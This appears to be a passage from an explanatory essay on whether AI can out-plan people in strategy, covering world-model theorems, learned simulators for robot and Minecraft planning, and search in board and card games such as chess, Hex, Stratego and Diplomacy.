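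A price war breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. It requires that the agent see the full state of the environment, that the probabilities stay constant, and that every state be reachable from every other. But a rival's cash reserves are usually secret, customers' habits change, and a bankrupt rival doesn't come back. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that it may therefore be impossible to guarantee long-range competence where nobody can learn such a model.

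### Random choices and hidden facts

Two papers from 2026 relax some of these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For random agents in fully visible environments, goals of depth 2n + 1 give

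|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.4, a failure rate of 0.2 and goals of depth 121, the error is at most 0.12, compared with at most 0.07 under the original theorem. Randomness therefore makes the agent's knowledge harder to recover, but a successful agent must still have it.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose one outcome has a 75 per cent chance. Betting on it succeeds 75 per cent of the time and betting against it 25 per cent, so betting against it loses two-thirds of the achievable success. If the agent's average shortfall over all its bets is 5 per cent, it can pick the less likely side of a bet at least this clear-cut in no more than 7.5 per cent of them.

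Nayebi's result also implies that the agent needs a memory. Two rivals might charge the same price today, though one took out a large loan last year. The right bet is that the indebted rival will leave and the other will stay, each with 75 per cent confidence. An agent that doesn't remember the loan will treat them alike and lose at least a third of the achievable success on average.

A single bet shows only which outcome the agent considers more likely, so a belief of 60 per cent looks the same as one of 90 per cent. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probability by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. But the agent still need only know what its tasks test, and knowing the effects of interventions does not in general determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action.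 The trial in growing towns, for example, gave the success rate with and without the cut but did not show which towns the cut had harmed.

### Causal knowledge in language models

These theorems would apply to a language model only if it performed well enough on the right tasks, and tests of causal reasoning are not always the right tasks. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large general-purpose models had achieved leading accuracy on causal-reasoning benchmarks, but researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes. A model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because it has read that statement thousands of times.

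One way to detect reliance on memory is to change a question so that the remembered answer no longer fits. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg cite a 2024 study by Hong and others in which slight changes to the wording of well-known puzzles, such as the Monty Hall problem about choosing between three doors, made language models perform much worse than people. The models' mistakes were obvious to people. This is good evidence that the models of the time relied on memory for those puzzles, but weak evidence about later models.

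Predicting the results of experiments is a more direct test, because an experiment that changes something and measures the effect is an intervention. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Luo and others on neuroscience as one of several cases of superior forecasting by language models. Such a test can show causal knowledge only if the result was not in the model's training data, so unpublished experiments are the safest choice. The experiments should also differ enough from earlier ones that a model can't succeed by repeating the usual finding. The crowdfunding tournament avoided leaked answers by using live projects, but it did not test predictions about interventions.

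### Can prediction replace theory?

Felin and Holweg doubt that any amount of prediction from past data can replace causal reasoning about what does not yet exist. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. They argue that its answers would contradict Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because nearly all its training texts would support the opposite view. The model would have no way to tell Galileo's unpopular but correct belief from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's popular but false belief in astrology.

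Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. Lord Kelvin also considered it impossible, and aviation pioneers kept failing, sometimes fatally. Felin and Holweg argue that someone who simply followed the evidence would have given up. The Wright brothers instead asked why earlier attempts had failed, and divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and found that the figures they had taken from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal overstated lift.

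In Pearl's terms, LeConte had an association between weight and flight among birds, and he used it to answer a question about intervention, namely what would happen if someone built a flying machine. The causal hierarchy theorem supports Felin and Holweg here. No number of bird records could have settled the question. The Wrights made progress because they varied the wings and measured the effect.

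But the comparison lets the Wrights run wind tunnel experiments while limiting the AI to existing text. A fair test would let both run experiments. The hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a machine from learning causes by intervening. The theorems about successful agents apply however the agent was built or trained, so an AI that adapts well to enough changes in its environment has a causal model, even if it was first trained to predict the next word.

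Felin and Holweg also overstate the link between believing something and testing it. Suppose a careful forecaster in 1900 had given the Wrights a 2 per cent chance of success. If their experiments cost $10,000 and a working aeroplane was worth $1 million, the expected return would have been $20,000, twice the cost. The forecaster could have followed the evidence, expected the brothers to fail and still paid for their wind tunnel. Deciding this way also avoids having to tell in advance which unlikely beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time, which Felin and Holweg acknowledge is hard. They also say they chose flight as their example opportunistically. Many people who ignored the evidence with equal confidence were wrong.

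Their argument is stronger on where new ideas come from. The forecaster can judge the wind tunnel only after someone has thought of it, and dividing flight into three problems was a large part of the Wrights' achievement. Felin and Holweg wrote that AI could not solve problems unlike those in its training data, and cited a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet as a test of that ability. Models have since become much better at these puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version.

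A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to experimentation because the system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions used to compare models. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only restate what people already know. Felin and Holweg accept that future systems might acquire the abilities they describe. They also consider deciding which problem is worth solving to be a higher form of intelligence. These puzzles do not test that ability because their designers have already chosen the problem.

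In business, the number of possible experiments may be a tighter limit than the ability to learn from them. The coffee firm can try a lower price in twenty towns and compare them with twenty others, but it can't repeatedly drive the same rival out of the market to see what works. A local trial might not predict the rival's response to a national price cut, because the rival could ignore a cut in a few towns but not one across the whole country.

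## Learned simulators of the world

A firm that can't repeat a real price war might rehearse one in a simulator, as pilots rehearse engine failures. Programmers can write a simulator for a game with known rules, but nobody knows the rules of a market well enough to do the same. Researchers instead train neural networks on recordings of what happened, so that the networks can act as simulators. Robots and game-playing programs can now plan with these learned world models, mostly a few seconds ahead. Longer plans are harder because errors build up and because a planner tends to pick plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

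### Planning inside a model

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a robot arm that plans in this way. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of video to fill in hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a compressed description of the hidden part, so it can ignore details such as the position of every blade of grass. They then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a second network, which predicts how the description changes when the arm moves. A photograph of the finished task serves as the goal, and planning takes six steps:

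1. The system encodes the camera image as a long list of numbers, the *state*, and does the same for the goal photograph.
2. It draws several hundred candidate sequences of movements at random.
3. For each candidate, it predicts the state after the first movement, feeds that prediction back in with the second movement, and continues to the end.
4. It scores each candidate by how close the final predicted state is to the goal.
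5. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this for several rounds.
6. The arm makes the first movement of the winning sequence, and the system takes a new image and plans again.

The score of a sequence of T movements is

E(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>) = ‖P(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub>; s, z) − g‖<sub>1</sub>.

Here z is the current image in encoded form, s is the arm's position, g is the encoded goal, and P is the state the model predicts after the last movement. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If the predicted state were (0.2, 0.7) and the goal (0.5, 0.6), the score would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Real states contain about 360,000 numbers. The planner looks for the sequence of movements with the lowest score.

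A low score means only that the predicted scene resembles the photograph, so it is a poor guide when the arm must first move away from the goal, for example to fetch a cup from the other side of the table. For such tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the system two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The arm then succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box. Octo, a robot model that imitates human operators and does not plan, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. In one of the two laboratories, the planner considered only one movement at a time and took 16 seconds over each. The arm needed up to 18 movements, but people had already worked out the order of the stages.

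### How errors grow

Assran and colleagues say that planning further ahead is hard because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate. Suppose a model misplaces a cup by 1 millimetre at every step, always in the same direction, and each step also multiplies the existing error by some factor. The factor is below 1 for a cup sliding into a corner, because the cup ends up in the same place from many starting points. It is above 1 for a cup near the edge of a table, because a small difference in position determines whether the cup falls.

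| Steps ahead | Error, factor 0.9 | Error, factor 1 | Error, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 20 | 8.8 mm | 20 mm | 57 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1,164 mm |

If the task can tolerate an error of 50 millimetres, the model is accurate enough for 50 steps when the factor is 1, but for only 18 when it is 1.1. Halving the one-step error extends those limits to 100 and 25 steps. So when errors multiply, even a much more accurate model lets the planner look only a little further ahead.

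Replanning helps because each new camera image replaces a chain of predictions with an observation. An arm that can pick the cup up again loses little by starting with a poor plan. The coffee firm can also revise its plan during a price war, but it has to decide whether to start the war before seeing any results.

Another remedy is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a robot model that predicts in small steps with one that jumps to a later moment. To predict two seconds ahead, the first needs up to 16 steps and the second needs one. The small-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-jump model beyond a second and a half.

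### Planning at several scales

A hierarchical planner uses both kinds of model. The upper level plans in large steps towards the final goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the lower level, which works out the individual movements. Similarly, a manager might plan a year by quarters, then plan the weeks needed to reach the first quarter's target.

With this method, a real robot arm moved a cup to its destination in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent, given only a photograph of the final result. The single-level planner from *V-JEPA 2* failed every time without the extra photographs of intermediate stages. The upper level therefore found stages that people previously had to supply, even though it had learned from clips no longer than four seconds.

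Results are more mixed on Push-T, a simulated task where the planner must push a T-shaped block to a target position. Researchers make it harder by choosing a target more time steps away. The table combines results for a larger world model, from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, with results for a smaller one, from *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
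|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, one level | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| Larger model, two levels | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Smaller model, one level | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Smaller model, two levels | 89% | 39% | 15% |

The second level helped the larger model a great deal at long distances but made the smaller one worse. Caselli and colleagues traced the problem to the intermediate targets. When they replaced the planner's targets with real states from recorded runs, success at 50 steps rose from 39 to 73 per cent. The planner had been exploiting an error in the model. It chose large moves that the model predicted would end almost exactly at the goal, even closer than the moves that had really reached it, but the states the model predicted along the way were far from the real ones.

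This can happen to any planner that uses a faulty model to pick the best-looking option. Suppose the coffee firm compares 1,000 plans that are all worth nothing, and its model's estimates are each off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1 million. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about $3.2 million. With only ten plans, it would appear to be worth about $1.5 million.

Caselli and colleagues reduced the problem by making the upper level search only near moves that appeared in the training data. Success rose to 64 per cent at 50 steps and 33 per cent at 75, in each case with the best method of carrying out the plan. A similar restriction would keep a business planner close to strategies that firms have already tried, which is safer but gives up some of the original plans that people hope to get from an AI.

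Some of the failures at long distances come from poor search. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons*, compared several search methods on Push-T. A standard method like the one in the six steps above succeeded 61 per cent of the time with plans of 40 steps and 3 per cent with plans of 80. Their own method, which adjusts the movements and the imagined states between them together, succeeded 59 per cent of the time with plans of 40 steps and 10 per cent with plans of 80.

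In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level of the hierarchy learns its own description of the world. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with one level, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four. The upper levels kept track of where the robot was but lost the exact position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead and isn't needed to plan a route through the maze.

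But the most predictable information isn't always the most useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on real robot videos with changing backgrounds, it learned the easily predicted backgrounds and lost track of the robot's arm. Its plans were useless until they also trained it to infer which action had led from one state to the next. A model of the coffee trade could go wrong in the same way by learning the seasonal pattern of demand and ignoring the rival. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the repaired model only by comparing its plans with recorded human movements, not by running it on a physical robot.

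### Practice in an imagined world

The Dreamer programs practice inside a world model, trying out actions and reinforcing those that lead to reward. They learn a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from what the agent currently observes. After practice, the agent acts by following the policy, without searching. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a specially arranged series of lessons. Diamonds are hard to get because the player must first gather materials and make a series of tools. Every Dreamer agent in that experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, and none of the rival programs did.

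In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without letting it play the real game, Minecraft. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only in its own simulator. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 test games, each an hour long. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29 per cent of them. An agent based on Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent after learning to imitate the same human players.

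Dreamer 4 does not plan 24,000 steps ahead. Its simulator can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play. During training, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997, so at 20 steps per second a reward 12 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues also gave the agent a fixed list of subtasks leading to the diamond. The agent learned how to do each subtask, but people had already made the long-range plan, as with the robot arm and its extra photographs.

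Interactive video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 cover a much wider range of scenes. They generate each frame in response to the user's actions, so the user can move through the scene. Hafner and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that such models still struggled with the precise physics of objects. To compare simulators, they had a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks inside each one. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's simulator and 5 in the best earlier simulator. They could not include Genie 3 because it accepted only camera movements and a single button for interacting with things.

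One of the earlier simulators wrongly filled in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. An agent that practised there might learn that it can complete a wall by placing a few blocks.

### Accurate predictions from a faulty map

That mistake is easy to see on a screen, but others stay hidden as long as conditions are normal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed a legal turn and could give directions between places. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over others. When the researchers forced detours, the networks often failed to find a way to the destination.

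Vafa and colleagues devised two tests that a network with a correct map would pass. It should accept the same onward turns after two routes that end at the same junction, and different sets of turns after two routes that end at different junctions. A network can fail these tests and still predict ordinary journeys well, because ordinary journeys rarely expose the errors in its map. Networks trained on random wandering coped better with detours than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because wandering includes many more wrong turns. Records of successful firms may have the same weakness as efficient taxi routes, since they contain little about how to recover from a bad position.

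In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a meaningless formula instead of Newton's law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the law behind them, much as Kepler described the planets' paths before Newton explained them.

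These findings matter for planning because a plan is often meant to create unusual conditions. A model of the coffee market could predict monthly sales accurately for years while two large firms compete, then fail as soon as one leaves. If one firm plans a price cut that is profitable only if its rival leaves, the model would be least reliable in the case that the plan depends on.

### From objects to people

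The robot and Minecraft models learn mostly from recordings and need little information about who did what, which would help in business. When Hafner and colleagues gave their simulator the players' actions for only 100 hours of its recordings, its accuracy improved by 85 to 100 per cent as much as it did with the actions for all of them, depending on the measure. A simulator of a business might likewise learn mostly from market records and need only a modest number of cases in which the managers' decisions are known.

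However, a robot's camera captures most of what matters to the person controlling it, whereas business records often leave out why managers acted. If managers cut prices where they expected demand to grow, the model could again wrongly attribute that growth to the cuts. Business goals, such as being profitable and having a good reputation, are also harder to specify because they can't be shown in a photograph, as a cup on a shelf can.

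The biggest difference is that a rival's next move depends on what it believes. Suppose the rival has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the market if it thinks the coffee firm can afford a long price war, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. The simple price cut then gains $8 million in the first case and loses $12 million in the second, by the earlier formula, 40p − 20. Announcing a large loan could therefore be worth $20 million by changing the rival's mind, even if the firm never spends the money. To capture this, the model's state needs to include not only prices, sales and cash but also what the rival believes about the firm's cash, and perhaps what it thinks the firm will do next.

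Nobody can observe such beliefs directly, but a model can infer them from behaviour. One method, which cognitive scientists call *inverse planning*, is to work out which goals and beliefs would have made a person's actions sensible. Suppose a rival that intends to stay in the market would take out a loan 60 per cent of the time, and one that intends to leave would do so 10 per cent of the time. If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, seeing the loan raises the probability that the rival intends to stay from 50 per cent to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 per cent. The result depends on knowing how such firms behave, and a clever rival might take out the loan just to look determined.

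Tests that deal with people's intentions still mostly cover physical scenes. In *Thinking Ahead*, Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured what they call foresight in models that take both images and text. Each model saw three seconds of video from a car, along with the car's path, and answered questions about up to the next 12 seconds. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 49 per cent. No model was right more than 38 per cent of the time when asked what the nearest pedestrian intended to do within three seconds. Scores ranged from 5 to 24 per cent on questions about what would happen if the car did something different, such as turning left.

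These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Training on about 18,000 similar questions raised a small model's score from 5 to 50 per cent on the questions about different actions, but only from 20 to 29 per cent on those about pedestrians' intentions.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of higher-order planning, because the test apparently assumes that other road users don't react to the car's new path. A program determined the correct answers by checking whether that path would cross the other road users' recorded paths. A firm in a price war mainly needs to predict how its rival will react.

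Gong and colleagues also gave the models extra video of the future, generated by driving simulators, and the models' answers improved. Generated video from a different scene made the answers worse than no extra video. The simulators' predictions therefore contained useful information about the scene, though how much they helped varied between simulators.

### Whether planning needs a separate simulator

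Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* and *H-JEPA*, holds that planning requires a model that predicts the results of actions, and that training a system to predict text is the wrong way to get one. Others think that language models acquire world models anyway, because doing so helps them predict text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network chose moves that fit the new position.

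The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "world model", a term Psenka and colleagues call "quite overloaded". It can mean a model that explicitly predicts the next state from an action, or a reliable internal record of the situation, such as the position on a board. The Othello experiment is good evidence for an internal record and weaker evidence for explicit prediction. The results with taxi routes and orbits show that a network can have part of a world model, enough for ordinary cases but not for unusual ones.

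The theorem that capable agents contain world models supports LeCun's view that planners need one, but it gives no reason to prefer a separate simulator to a language model. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* offers a more direct comparison in robots. It tests its hierarchical planner against π0.5-DROID, a model that follows instructions in words and produces movements without searching through a simulator. π0.5-DROID succeeded in 68 per cent of trials with the cup, against the planner's 70 per cent, but in only 36 per cent with the box, against 60 per cent. The planner had also learned from far less data. A separate simulator was therefore unnecessary for the cup task, but it seems to have made learning more efficient.

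In strategy, language models ranked projects well in the crowdfunding tournament without a separate simulator. It is not yet known whether a language model could plan a price war that way.

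## What extra search buys

The third premise is that machines can use their causal knowledge to search further than people do. Board games are the best place to test it, because programs already out-plan every human player in many of them. Faster computers contributed to that success, but speed alone adds few steps of foresight. Programs gain many more by choosing better which moves to examine and by evaluating positions more accurately.

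### Why depth is expensive

Since b options per step give b<sup>d</sup> sequences of d steps, a program that can examine N sequences reaches a depth of about

d = ln N / ln b.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. With a million times more computation, a program that searches every move can look about four moves further ahead (ln 1,000,000 / ln 35 ≈ 3.9), or two by each player. The gain is larger if the program can ignore most of the options.

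| Options per step | Steps added by a million times more computation |
|---|---|
| 35 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 19.9 |

A program that examines a billion chess sequences can look about 6 steps ahead if it considers 35 options at each step, and about 12 steps ahead if it considers only 6. To reach 12 steps through speed alone, while still considering 35 options at each step, it would have to examine roughly a billion times as many sequences.

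A search can safely skip some options. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. As soon as it finds a reply that lets the opponent take its queen for nothing, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. Programmers call this *alpha-beta pruning*. At best, it reduces the number of positions the program must examine to about its square root, so considering 35 options per turn takes about as much work as considering 6 without pruning.

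Other shortcuts carry a risk. A program looking for a route from Edinburgh to London can save time by trying the cities closest to London first. But Rovatsos explains in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* that rules of thumb like this can make a search miss a solution that exists. How much a planner gains from a shortcut depends on how often the options it discards are bad.

### Search guided by learned judgement

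For decades, the strongest chess engines searched very fast and judged positions by rules that human experts had refined by hand. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced those rules with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Their program, AlphaZero, started with random moves and was given only the rules of the game.

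AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, higher for more promising moves. The value estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy limits the breadth of the search and the value limits its depth. The program doesn't need to follow a line to checkmate if the network can estimate the result after ten moves.

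The program then runs many simulations from the current position, a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. In each one it works down the tree, choosing moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far and have had few visits. A common form of the rule is to choose the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, P is the move's probability under the policy, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c determines how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations.

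| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has looked better so far, because the program has examined B much less. The program hasn't yet tried C, which the policy rates poorly, but C's score will rise as N grows. A low rating therefore delays a move without permanently ruling it out. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. In the end, the program favours the move with the most visits.

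Search also improves the network. After each game, training adjusts the value to predict the actual result and the policy to match the moves the search ranked highest. The network gradually learns to predict directly what it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, with a minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. With an effective 6 options per step, Stockfish's higher speed would let it search nearly four steps further ahead, but AlphaZero's better judgement more than made up for this. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match did not compare them at equal computing power. Barak and Edelman point out that later versions of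 Stockfish did well without reinforcement learning, so self-play may not be the only way to acquire such judgement.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of chess to work out where each move led. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which lacks this advantage and searches inside a model it has learned from play.

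MuZero's model turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after each imagined move. It is trained only to predict the immediate reward, the best next move and the eventual result, not to reproduce the board or the screen. It can therefore leave out details that don't affect the decision, unlike the robot model that learned the background and lost track of the arm. However, MuZero needs a great many results to learn from.

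In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero. It also performed about as well as a search that used the true rules when both had 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, extra search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate. MuZero also played these games well with a single simulation, which suggests that its policy had already learned most of what search could find.

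### Practice as a substitute for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. With each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until no search was left to remove.

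Jones was surprised that the exchange rate was so even, because training usually takes far more computation than a single search. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might encounter. Training is therefore worthwhile for decisions that recur often, such as setting the weekly price of coffee machines. A firm that faces one price war in a decade has more reason to use its computation to search for a response to that price war.

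In Hex, a network with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that doubling a player's computation gives the same odds in a very simple game, where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Perhaps more computation in Hex likewise just gives a player more strategies to pick from, though Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly steady gains from computation in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

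These gains stop when play becomes perfect. Jones's best networks matched a program that plays perfectly on a 9 × 9 board, so more computation could not improve their results. Each increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Real-world strategy is presumably far from perfect, but luck may stop the gains before it gets there.

### Hidden information and several players

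Unlike chess and Hex players, poker players can't see the whole state of the game, and this changes what a good plan is. Suppose a player bets $100 into a pot that already holds $100. An opponent who calls gains $200 if the bet is a bluff and loses $100 if it isn't, so calling is profitable if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. Whether a bluff is a good move therefore depends on how often the player would bluff with other cards. A planner has to choose how often to make each move across all the situations that look the same to its opponent, so it can't search forward from the actual cards alone.

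Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's programs Libratus and Pluribus solved this problem well enough to beat top professionals, first at two-player poker and then at poker with several players. But the usual methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In Texas hold'em poker, a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways.

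*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew it would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, whereas an earlier program, DeepNash, cost millions of dollars to train and still lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

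Ataraxos has one network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces and another that proposes moves. Before each move, it samples many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its candidate moves in each and shifts towards the moves that do best. The table gives its strength in Elo points with different amounts of search.

| Search | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2,095 |
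| 10 steps deep, 200 simulations | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 40 steps deep, 1,000 simulations | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 40 steps deep, 1,000 simulations, no limit on departures from the network | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The search that Ataraxos used against Niemeijer added 123 Elo points for about 300 times the computation per move. By the usual Elo formula, the version with search would be expected to score 67% against the network alone. In Hex, doubling the training computation gave about the same advantage. Stratego ratings understate some differences, because strong players choose many moves partly at random, and a better search method might gain more. Search also helped against a human opponent in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The network alone beat Niemeijer 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, and the version with search later beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

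The last row of the table shows that search can make play worse. Ataraxos normally stays close to the moves its network proposes. Without that limit, the same search made it much weaker than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search exploited quirks of its simulated opponent that real opponents don't share. The coffee firm could make the same mistake by working out an elaborate plan against an imagined rival that thinks exactly as it does.

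Search can still do a great deal when the program already has good judgement to guide it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first program to surpass people at a form of chess in which players can't see the whole board. Obscuro relies on search during the game and runs on an ordinary computer. But it evaluates positions using the chess engine Stockfish, so other people had already done much of the work of developing its judgement.

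Even perfect knowledge of the future may add little once play is good. *AlphaDefect* (2026) tests this in the card game Slay the Spire 2, where players don't know which cards they will draw next. It compares a search that uses only the information a player would have with one that is given the true future. Over 618 positions from the third act of the game, the win rate with the true future was only 2.8 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 0 to 5.5). Earlier choices had probably decided many of those games, so foresight might help more near the start.

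Diplomacy is closer to real strategy because it involves negotiation. Seven players talk in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. Cicero scored well above the human average in an anonymous online league, but the league was not a contest against the world's best players, so the result is weaker evidence of superhuman planning than Ataraxos's.

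### What the games leave out

Each of these games resembles a price war in some ways and leaves out others.

| Game | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go and Hex | A huge number of possible plans | Secrets and chance |
| Poker | Hidden cards, chance and bluffing | Negotiation and binding contracts |
| Stratego | Much more hidden information | Allies and shared interests |
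| Diplomacy | Alliances, promises and betrayal | Actions outside a fixed list |

All of them have fixed rules. As Rovatsos explains, ordinary search assumes that the planner knows every way the situation can change and that each action has its expected effect. The coffee firm's rival could make a move that nobody had listed, such as merging with the firm's main supplier.

Games can also be restarted and played quickly. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself in a week. The same number of three-year price wars, fought one after another, would take 489 million years. A game also has a clear winner, whereas a price war can leave a firm with more customers but less money, and its owners may disagree about whether it won.

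Sokota and colleagues therefore claim that their methods suit problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. The third premise is well supported for such problems. For markets and politics, it depends on whether anyone can build a good enough model. If the model is poor, a planner that searches it harder may do worse, as the unrestrained version of Ataraxos did.

### Teaching the plans to people

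People may be able to understand the idea behind AlphaZero's best moves without the full proof that they are right. These moves can look like opaque plans because the search evaluates thousands of positions, and the full proof might be the enormous tree that Barak and Edelman describe. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many familiar human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games.

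In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people didn't already have. They compared the network's internal activity along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with its activity along worse lines, and treated each simple pattern that separated the two as a possible concept.

They then gave examples of each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the concepts that helped it choose better moves in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of them. From the rest, they kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could describe better than patterns from human games did.

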